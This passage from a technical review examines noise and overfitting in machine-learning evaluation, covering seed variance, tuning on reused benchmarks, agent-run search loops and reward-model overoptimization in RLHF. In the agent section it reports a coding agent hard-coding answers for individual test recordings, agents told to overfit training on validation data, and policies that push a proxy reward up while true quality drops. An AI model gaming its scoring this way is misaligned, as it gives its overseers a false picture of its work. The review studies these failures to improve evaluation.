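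The researchers then re-evaluated a larger group of published models with the same setup for all of them, using ten seeds on the small tests, including AIME'25, the following year's competition. Most models scored lower on AIME'25 than on the previous year's test, including models that nobody had trained further, so it is a harder test. It is therefore more useful to compare how far each model beat its own starting model on the two tests.

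| Model after reinforcement learning | Starting model | Lead on AIME'24 | Lead on AIME'25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| II-Thought | R1-Distill-1.5B | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

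The three Open-RS models, whose creators had reported gains of 10 to 15%, beat their starting model by 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME'24. Of the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust and significant gains across the tests. Reinforcement learning helped models that started from Qwen's base versions more, and their gains were significant on the larger tests too. Models given supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better on the new questions. One of them, OpenThinker, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25.

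LIMR's 10.0-point lead on AIME'24 is about six standard errors, given ten evaluations of each model, so luck in generating answers can't explain it. But the lead disappeared on the next year's questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the developers chose configurations by their AIME'24 results, trained on similar problems, or did something else that suited those 30 questions.

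Their verdicts may sometimes be too harsh. They plot the new methods' averages against the spread of individual scores from R1-Distill-1.5B, and infer that the methods don't significantly outperform it because their averages fall inside that spread. An average of ten evaluations varies much less than a single evaluation, so an average can lie inside that spread and still be significantly higher. STILL-3's 6.0-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, for instance, although the text lists it among the models with no significant improvement. (On the other five tests its lead was between −0.5 and 1.7 points.)

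All of these tests use math problems with checkable answers, so they give little direct evidence about tasks where people or models have to judge the answers. The ten seeds also varied only the evaluation. DeepScaleR's gain held across ten evaluations of one trained model, but nobody in the study retrained DeepScaleR to see whether its recipe would work as well a second time.

### Retraining with new seeds

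In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared training datasets and schedules by accuracy on 1,000 Greek questions. None of their versions beat the original model. They suspected the data and spent several weeks building five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed.

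The three trained models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Each model answered the same questions and always gave its most likely answer, so the 7.7-point range came from training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down five conclusions about the effects of their data and training schedules. Each effect was smaller than 7.7 points, so they withdrew all five conclusions.

A margin of error calculated from the number of questions, which was ±3.4 points for this test, would not have shown how much scores varied between seeds. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points. The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

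The three scores also don't look much like draws from a normal distribution. Two are nearly equal and one is far lower, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. The model from the low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. If noise usually takes this form, the best of 20 equally good configurations would score only about 2.5 points above the average run, much less than the formula for normally distributed noise predicts. An unlucky baseline would be the greater danger, because a team that trains its baseline once would have a one-in-three chance of getting a bad run, and almost any new method would then appear to gain more than 7 points.

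Only one accuracy difference remained after accounting for noise, a 6.9-point gap between training recipes. It is smaller than the 7.7-point range, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The paper's claim that selecting training data "does nothing" is too strong. Models trained on selected examples scored 69.5 and those trained on randomly chosen examples scored 69.0, but with this much noise, the real effect could still be several points.

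Training noise is sometimes smaller than this. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), three seeds of a small Gemma model gave standard deviations of at most 1.2 points, well below the reported gains. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI coding agents tried to improve a small language model, reports standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points over three training seeds, with one of 6.9 on coding tasks. Noise can also differ between measurements of the same model. In the Greek study, all three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and typical reasoning lengths stayed between 132 and 152 words, while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. Because noise depends on both the setup and the score, a team has to measure it for its own.

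What a repeat includes matters as much as how many there are. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats only the last stage of a training pipeline, each time from the same partly trained model. Accuracy was 69.2% in the original run and 67.7% and 67.2% in the two repeats. The appendix points out that these figures don't measure variation across the full pipeline, because the earlier stages ran only once. (The original run had the highest accuracy of the three. That would happen one time in three by chance, and the same run was lowest on the paper's other measure.)

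*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) takes a broader approach, repeating fine-tuning five times on different random samples of the training documents. Each run had only 200 to 245 usable evaluation answers, so the spread in results across runs combines training noise with evaluation noise. That spread was small, which suggests that both kinds of noise were small in the one setting the researchers repeated.

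### When tuning makes the model worse

In the cases discussed so far, the winning configuration's score overstates its performance, but the configuration is still, on average, at least as good as the others. Tuning on noisy scores can also lead a team to choose a worse configuration than one it had already found.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated this with an artificial classification problem for which they could generate unlimited data and so measure true error. They created 1,000 datasets of 64 examples. For each, they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its cross-validation error, measured by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Averaged over the datasets, cross-validation error kept falling, but true error fell for the first 30 to 40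 steps and then slowly rose.

Tuning can lower true accuracy when the search can reach settings that fit the noise in a particular sample. This can't happen on average in the simple model with 20 configurations, where a higher measured score always makes a higher true score more likely. More hyperparameters give a search more ways to fit noise. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of their classifier on 13 standard datasets, one with a single sensitivity setting for all input features and one with a separate setting for each feature. The more flexible version can reproduce the simple one by making all its settings equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it had significantly higher test error on most of the datasets and significantly lower error on only one. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version had a better tuning score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better)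 but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, defined the problem precisely and measured how often it occurs. As a search proceeds, the configuration with the best validation score so far changes from time to time. Overtuning is the difference in true error between the current leader and the best of all the leaders up to that point:

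overtuning = test error of the current leader − lowest test error of any leader so far

Overtuning differs from selection bias, which is the gap between a configuration's validation score and its true performance. A winner can have a badly inflated score and still be the best choice, in which case there is no overtuning. To compare searches, Schneider and colleagues use relative overtuning, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later leader gets down to 15%, and the final choice has 16%. Overtuning is 1 point out of a possible improvement of 5, so relative overtuning is 1/5. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means that the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

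They calculated this for the published records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. About 10% had severe overtuning. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which test performance hardly improved, because dividing by a number near zero gives meaningless results. The rates varied a lot between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

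In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches from one of these studies, longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning, and repeated cross-validation reduced them by almost 40% compared with a single validation split. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model.

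Much of this evidence comes from small models trained on tabular data, so the 10% figure shouldn't be applied to language-model training. But the conditions that made overtuning worse also occur there, particularly when a team chooses among many flexible configurations by their scores on 30 questions. Repeated cross-validation is rarely practical for large models because it requires retraining for every split, but using more development questions and more seeds reduces the noise in a similar way. Setting aside extra data for choosing the final configuration is less certain to help. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which this made the chosen models worse because it left less data for the search.

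## Reusing one evaluation set across many rounds of tuning

The arithmetic for picking the best of 20 runs assumes that the team chose all 20 configurations before it saw any scores. In practice, a team uses each round's scores to decide what to train next. After thirty rounds, its configurations reflect a lot of information about the development set, some of it specific to the particular questions in that set. Adaptive overfitting happens when later choices fit chance features of those questions. It can happen without any training, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem for teams that use benchmark examples to choose a prompt and then report that prompt's score.

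### How earlier scores shape later models

As an extreme example, suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject makes up 400 random rules for answering them. The highest-scoring rule will get about 54.7% of the questions right on average, because of ordinary selection bias.

But the same person can use the scores to combine the rules, by reversing the answers of every rule that scored below 50% and letting all 400 vote on each question. After the reversals, each rule is right on about 51.3% of the test questions. The majority vote is right on about 69% of them, but it would be right on only half of any new questions.

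The usual correction for multiple tests doesn't catch this. It widens the margin of error based on how many models the team tested. For 401 models and 1,000 questions, the margin is about 7 points, so a score of 69% would be mistaken for real knowledge. The correction assumes that all 401 models were fixed in advance, but the last one depends on 400 above-or-below results. It could have been any of 2^400 models, and a valid correction would have to cover them all.

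The example simplifies an attack that Blum and Hardt described in 2015. Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Dwork and colleagues (2015) were among the first to study how much data an evaluation needs to withstand this kind of reuse. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that in the worst case, the number of test examples needed to score k models to a given accuracy grows like log k if the team fixed the models in advance, and like √k if each model can depend on earlier scores. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the number of examples needed in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second.

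Even √k holds only if the evaluator protects the test by adding carefully chosen noise to the scores. In the voting example, where nobody adds noise, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of rules. These results describe what someone could do when trying to exploit a test, so they don't show how much an ordinary team overfits.

### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

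After researchers had tuned image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% lower on the ImageNet ones, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*.

Despite those drops, the models kept nearly the same ranking, and accuracy on the new images rose roughly in a straight line with accuracy on the old ones. If years of tuning had mainly overfitted models to the old images, recent models should have lost much of their lead over earlier ones. Most of the drop more likely occurred because the new images differ somewhat from the old ones. A measured gain depends on the difference between two scores, so if a new method and its baseline both lose 12 points on fresh data, the gain was right even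 though both scores were too high.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Competitors see a public leaderboard during the contest, but Kaggle uses separate data for the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting in most competitions.

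*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measured how much choosing a configuration by its test score inflates the reported result. In each search, the researchers trained 30 random configurations and compared the one with the best test score to the one with the best validation score. Choosing by test score raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and in nearly half the searches both methods picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a much smaller paraphrase-recognition test, the inflation was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

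The researchers call this inflation adaptive overfitting, but a random search never uses one score to choose the next configuration, so they measured something closer to the selection bias described in the previous section. They acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more, and that their figures don't include the combined effect of many groups reusing one test set for years.

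### Why ordinary tuning stays far from the worst case

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues (2019), is that the models people compare tend to be very similar. Suppose two models each answer 80% of 5,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or 0.8 points. If both models are right or both are wrong on 95% of the questions, the standard deviation falls to √(0.05 / 5,000), or 0.3 points, so a team choosing between such similar models has much less noise to fit.

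The voting trick works well on yes-or-no questions, where a random rule starts at 50% accuracy, but Feldman and colleagues (2019) showed that it becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows.

Blum and Hardt's own explanation is based on how developers use feedback. They proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which releases a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin. With this restriction, the test data needed again grows like log k. They argued that researchers who respond only to convincing improvements are, in effect, already using a Ladder.

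Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protection extends to language models, which teams compare on many tasks at once. A model that isn't the best overall can still be the best at mathematics, or at some mixture of mathematics and coding, so many more models count as improvements. Allouah and Duchi proved that if users can weight the criteria however they like, the worst case returns to √k once the number of criteria is a modest multiple of log k.

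They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attack takes two existing models and creates thousands of "routers", which randomly assign each question to one of the two models. It then combines the more successful routers by majority vote. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The attack produced a false winner in 48.5% of trials on average when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, and in 95.2% when the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier one had beaten on every task. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rates under these two conditions were 0.8% and 99.2%.

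None of the final routers ranked first on the held-out questions. The experiments were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. But a lab that hillclimbs on a dozen target benchmarks gets feedback more like the second kind, so ImageNet's good record offers that lab only weak reassurance.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

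In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested another explanation, that successful training strategies are simple enough to describe very briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the strategy they settle on is often a list of familiar choices, such as a known architecture with a particular optimizer and learning rate.

The experiment used AI agents (instances of Claude Opus) because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of earlier results. An explorer agent edits a training script, trains a model, gets a validation score and repeats, sometimes for several hundred rounds. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, a compressor agent reads its logs and writes down the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer agent then trains a model using only that summary and the training data. It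 never sees the validation data, the explorer's code or the logs.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, training a small language model and training a reward model on human preference pairs. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, except for language modeling, which used 5 million tokens. On every task, the explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on holdout data it never saw.

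The reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints, including all four for the reward model. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In one language-modeling run with about 30 non-default settings, performance held up when the compressor shortened the summary to 16 tokens, but fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the batch size and two other settings no longer fit in the summary.

The count of 38 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reproducer passes if its score is within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms. On sentiment classification, where agents in the study reached 94.3% accuracy, anything above about 90% would pass, and reproducers given a blank summary averaged 91.1%. On the census task, the pass mark was about 78%, and reproducers given a blank summary scored 79.2%. The plotted scores are stronger evidence, since most reproducers are very close to the explorer.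 So are the blank-summary runs, which scored below the later models on all six tasks where the researchers tried them. Still, a 5% tolerance is too loose to show whether a gain of two or three points was real.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

A short description limits overfitting because there are only so many short descriptions. Suppose the researchers fix a list of M possible descriptions before anyone looks at the validation data. However many scores the explorer then sees, it can only end up at one of M models. A correction that covers all M is valid even though the explorer chose adaptively:

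margin of error = √(ln(2M / δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin fails, such as 0.05. The margin depends on M only through its logarithm, so the list can be very long, but not long enough to include every possible set of answers. With 5,000 yes-or-no questions, that list would need 2^5000 entries, and the margin would be 59 points, wide enough to allow for a model that has memorized the whole test.

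For 32-token summaries, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the formula alone gives a margin of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, since the formula counts every possible string of 32 tokens and most of those are gibberish. The formula also covers only the reproducer's model. Agreement between the two models suggests that the explorer didn't overfit, but it doesn't guarantee the explorer's own score.

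### One bit of feedback per round

Bertran and colleagues got a guarantee for the explorer itself by limiting its feedback. In this version, the explorer submits a model and is told only whether that model improved on the best so far. They based this on Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which also reports a rounded score after an improvement. The run ends after 50 models or seven improvements, and both limits must be set in advance.

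Everything the explorer learns from the validation data is now in the timing of the improvements. The first model always counts as one, so for the j-th improvement the number of possible histories is at most the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 rounds. That number takes the place of M in the formula. With 5,000 validation examples and a 5% chance of error split equally among the seven improvements, the margins are:

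| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Fourteen million possible histories only double the margin.

Limiting feedback to one bit per round isn't enough protection by itself. In the voting example, the person only needs to know whether each rule scored above 50%, which is one bit. About half of the answers are yes, and there are 2^400 possible histories. If the person were told only whether each rule set a new record, random rules would produce about six or seven records in 400 rounds, and there are fewer than 10^13 ways to arrange seven records.

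On all eight tasks, the explorer did at least as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores. Bertran and colleagues conclude that much of the useful information in a validation score is coarse, because the agent is often choosing between strategies that differ by a lot. For the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the formula gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

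If the error margins around an early model's score and a later model's score don't overlap, the improvement is very likely real, though this doesn't show which edit caused it.

### Making the agents overfit

If the compression explanation is right, a reproducer with a short summary shouldn't be able to repeat a gain that an agent made by exploiting particular validation examples. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels, which rewards memorization.

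The agents soon started training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. The method flagged a checkpoint when reproducers with 128-token summaries fell more than 5% short of the explorer. It flagged all 38 of these checkpoints and 6 of the other 64.

This is a useful check for blatant overfitting, but no run tested the situation that many language-model teams are in, where an agent sees only scores but tunes for hundreds of rounds against a very small set. The ordinary runs showed the agents only scores but used at least 5,000 validation examples. The deliberate runs combined direct access to the examples with aggressive instructions and, for some tasks, small validation sets. The guarantee doesn't help with very small sets either, because the margin at the seventh improvement would be 15 points with the 500 questions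 of MATH500 and 61 points with the 30 questions of AIME'24.

The argument also assumes that information about the validation data reaches the final model only through the summary or the feedback. Contamination could break this assumption, because most of the tasks use well-known public datasets, and Claude may have learned what works on them during pretraining, or even seen some of the answers. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorer needed many rounds to improve and that very short summaries failed, neither of which we'd expect if the agent already knew the best recipe. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out contamination, and suggest using datasets collected after Claude's training ended.

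### Tuning loops run by agents

Automated search makes this more pressing because it runs so many rounds. In Ning and colleagues' study, 900 of the trials were on a single task, Parameter Golf, which aims to lower the loss of a small language model within limits on size and time. Their agents ran about 18 trials an hour. After 36 improvements they had reduced the loss by 0.81%, using the same validation score to guide every step. If the score had instead been accuracy on 5,000 examples, with one-bit feedback, the guaranteed margin would have grown to about 12 points by the 36th improvement. That guarantee is far too weak to support a gain as small as 0.81%, though the gain may still be real.

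Late rounds also tend to produce smaller gains. Ji and Ding analyzed public logs from automated systems that try to improve published machine-learning code. In the first two iterations, 70% of modifications raised the measured score, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration on, 43% raised it, and the average gain was 0.3%. If the noise stays the same size while the real gains shrink, a growing share of the measured improvements will be due to luck.

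*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a loop that tried about 5,000 configurations of a video-safety classifier on one set of 592 videos. The system began each of nine versions by examining the previous version's mistakes on those videos and designing changes to fix them. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe videos) rose from 0.9499 for the original hand-written rules to 0.9851.

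The search for the last three versions covered 2,034 configurations and raised the score by 0.0016. The classifier missed two fewer unsafe videos and raised three more false alarms. Kim and Park warn that reusing an evaluation set this way risks adaptive overfitting, and they recommend keeping a separate test set for the final report. They also report "zero overfitting gap" from a check that leaves out one category of video at a time. But the system had already designed the classifier around its errors in every category, so the check can't rule out that the design is overfitted to those 592 videos.

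*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compares tuning loops with and without held-out data. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each wrote a program to identify Quran verses in speech-recognition transcripts. An empty program has an error score of 2.0, and lower is better. In the first study, each agent tuned its program on the same recordings used to score it, and a report after every trial listed the correct answers to the items the program had missed.

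Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude 0.078 over three runs each. The agents' results were fairly close for about the first 13 experiments. Claude then stopped, while Codex kept going and wrote special cases for individual recordings. Claude's final programs contained no verse numbers, while Codex's contained between 19 and 41, although that count may include a few legitimate constants.

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents about the held-out set, removed the correct answers from the reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized verse numbers disappeared. Two Codex runs still reached an error of about 0.008 on the recordings they could tune on, compared with 0.044 for the best Claude run. On the held-out recordings, the programs from those two Codex runs had errors of 0.087 and 0.079, and Claude's had an error of 0.080.

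A fivefold lead disappeared on new data, but the extra tuning doesn't seem to have done any harm. On the main parts of the task, identifying the verses and splitting the transcript between them, Codex had a lower average held-out error than Claude, 0.085 against 0.121. Codex's third run did much worse on the full score because it mistook one recording of something else for recitation, which alone worsened the score by 0.5. The researchers changed four things between the studies, so they can't tell which stopped the memorization. The task is also ordinary programming rather than model training, and each agent had only three runs.

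Many of the gains from automated search persist on held-out data. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), agents tuned models for 36 prediction tasks in three benchmark suites. The researchers then froze each selected configuration, retrained it and scored it once on held-out molecules. When they used the type of change that had done best on validation for each task, held-out gains averaged 0.013, 0.011 and 0.042 on the three suites. But the largest validation gain from any single type of change, 0.041 from changes to the models in one suite, shrank to 0.003 on held-out molecules. In another suite, adding training data improved validation performance by 0.022 but worsened held-out performance by 0.019.

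According to the paper, the first failure came from selecting among many noisy trials, and the second came from new training data that made the training set less like the test set. The second could have happened even if the agents had tried only one configuration.

A team that sees a disappointing held-out score and goes back to tuning has started using its held-out set as a development set. *SoL-Pi* (2026), an automated search for ways to make AI agents use fewer tokens, prohibits this. If a finished candidate fails on the held-out benchmark, the researchers reject it and don't use the result to guide further search.

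## Why scores from RLHF runs are hard to compare

In RLHF, the score usually comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as a judge, and both only approximate what people prefer. Tuning can therefore raise the score without making the answers better, even on new prompts. By testing on new prompts, a team can find out that it has fitted its model to the old ones, but not whether the score measures the right thing.

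### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. Human ratings for so many models would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold model's score during the optimization.

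The gold score, which counts as the true reward in this setup, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When they trained with PPO, the true reward fitted this formula:

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward fell more slowly. In the invented example below, a is 1 and b is 0.3. The last column assumes that the reward model's own score rises in proportion to d, which is roughly the pattern Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

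| d | KL divergence | True reward | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| 16.8 | 282 | 2.6 | 16.8 |

Moving from d = 5 to d = 10.3 raises the true reward by about 20% with no change of algorithm. Longer training alone may produce this gain. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long would double d. If the team then continues to d = 15, the reward model's score rises by almost half, but the true reward drops by 0.3.

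The strength of the KL penalty also affects how far the policy has moved from its starting point by the end of a run. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, in that the true reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They warn that this result could be sensitive to other hyperparameters. If a team retunes the penalty while introducing a new loss function, part of the gain may therefore come from stopping nearer the peak in true reward.

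Some of the gap between the two rewards is ordinary selection bias. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the share of any improvement that is real follows the same formula as for the best of 20 noisy runs. But more seeds or repeated scoring won't average this noise away, because a reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same answer.

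Noise of this kind would slow the growth of the true reward but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### Later work on the curve

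DPO has no separate reward model but has much the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. It reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits results from DPO-type methods with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, dispute a related claim, that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. They proved that the best possible policy for a KL penalty of strength β gains exactly this much reward over the model it started from:

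reward gain = β × (KL(policy ‖ starting model) + KL(starting model ‖ policy))

This holds for any distribution of rewards. If the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, both KL terms equal σ² / 2β² and the gain is σ × √(2 × KL). The square-root rule is therefore a special case. It can't hold in general, because the gain has to level off if no answer can score above some maximum.

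Their formula is about the reward model's own score. They also showed why a weak penalty makes a faulty reward model more dangerous. The best policy weights each answer by exp(reward / β), so an answer that the reward model overrates by half a point gets an extra factor of exp(0.5 / β), which is 1.6 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.1.

How much optimization a reward model can stand also depends on its training data. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't find a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like:

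√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence from the starting model that the team allows. Once K passes roughly ln M, moving further from the starting model brings no more true reward and risks losing some. To test the claim about data, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on them, and recorded the peak true reward for each amount of data.

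The square root of ln M fitted those peaks well, but so did ln M. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, they explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, respectively, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. The experiment ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest, so some of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts. They also optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled answers and never trained a policy.

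The decline isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose score is always the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so picking the top answer does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A team therefore can't assume that someone else's curve applies to its own reward model.

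### Comparing runs at the same KL divergence

One algorithm can produce such different results at different distances that two final scores are a poor basis for comparing algorithms. For example, a new algorithm might follow the curve d × (0.97 − 0.3 × ln d), which is slightly below the baseline's curve everywhere. If the team stops the baseline at d = 5 and the new algorithm at d = 10.3, the new algorithm scores 2.8 and the baseline scores 2.6. At equal distances the new algorithm scores lower, by 0.15 at d = 5 and 0.31 at d = 10.3.

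Comparing the methods at matched KL divergence would get this right. Plotting both full curves is better still, because it also shows that the baseline has the higher peak. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) do this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They pool the checkpoints from all seeds (usually eight), group them by KL divergence, and plot the average true reward in each group.

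Matching KL divergence does not correct for unequal tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried a range of settings for PPO and GRPO on a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model and a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model. For each run, they reported the largest reward gain reached while KL divergence stayed within a limit of 9.14 for safety and 7.96 for summarization.

| Task and algorithm | Runs | Lowest gain | Median gain | Highest gain |
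| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, GRPO | 13 | 1.886 | 2.066 | 2.117 |
| Safety, PPO | 13 | 0.918 | 1.698 | 2.084 |
| Summarization, GRPO | 15 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Summarization, PPO | 15 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 0.214 |

On the safety task, the best PPO run gained more than twice as much as the worst within the same KL limit. On summarization, one PPO run with a penalty of 0.007 gained 0.163, and another with a penalty of 0.005 gained 0.011, though all their other listed settings were the same. Someone who ran PPO once could have come away with almost any opinion of it. (The two algorithms' sweeps covered different settings, so the table is not a fair ranking of them.)

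Chance seems to matter too. Two GRPO runs on the safety task had identical listed settings, yet one gained 2.104 and the other 1.909, a difference nearly as large as the whole range for GRPO on that task. The runs may also have differed in a setting that the researchers didn't list. For summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two highest-scoring PPO runs out of their main comparison because the results were too noisy, and used a run that gained 0.187. That choice seems sensible, but it could also change the reported gap. All of these gains are in scores from the reward model used to train the policies, so they don't show how much better the answers became.

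KL divergence is also a flawed measure of optimization, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare how hard different algorithms have optimized. They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, but it eventually reached a higher true reward. Comparing the two at the same low KL divergence would make best-of-n look like the better method. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as using different synonyms, which adds KL divergence without changing quality.

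Comparing versions at the same KL divergence can also be unfair to a new version trained on more preference data. If Aouad and colleagues' rule is roughly right, ten times as many preference comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by about 2.3. Comparing both versions at the KL divergence that was best for the old one would then stop the new one too early.

Outside simulations, the larger obstacle is that nobody has a gold model. A team can plot its reward model's score at every checkpoint for almost nothing, but it has to pay people to judge answers to plot the true reward, so it will probably do that at only a few checkpoints.

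### When the reward model changes between rounds

Teams can limit overoptimization by regularly updating the reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model learns from the starting model's answers, which mostly deserve low rewards, so it becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Teams therefore collect human judgements on the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week.

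Reward scores from different rounds are hard to compare because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score would leave the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. The following example uses invented average scores from two reward models.

| Policy | First reward model | Second reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After round 1 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
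| After round 2 | not scored | 2.0 |

The second reward model scores the round 2 policy 1.2 points higher than the round 1 policy. But if the team scores each policy with the reward model that trained it, the score falls from 3.0 to 2.0, and round 2 seems to have made the policy worse.

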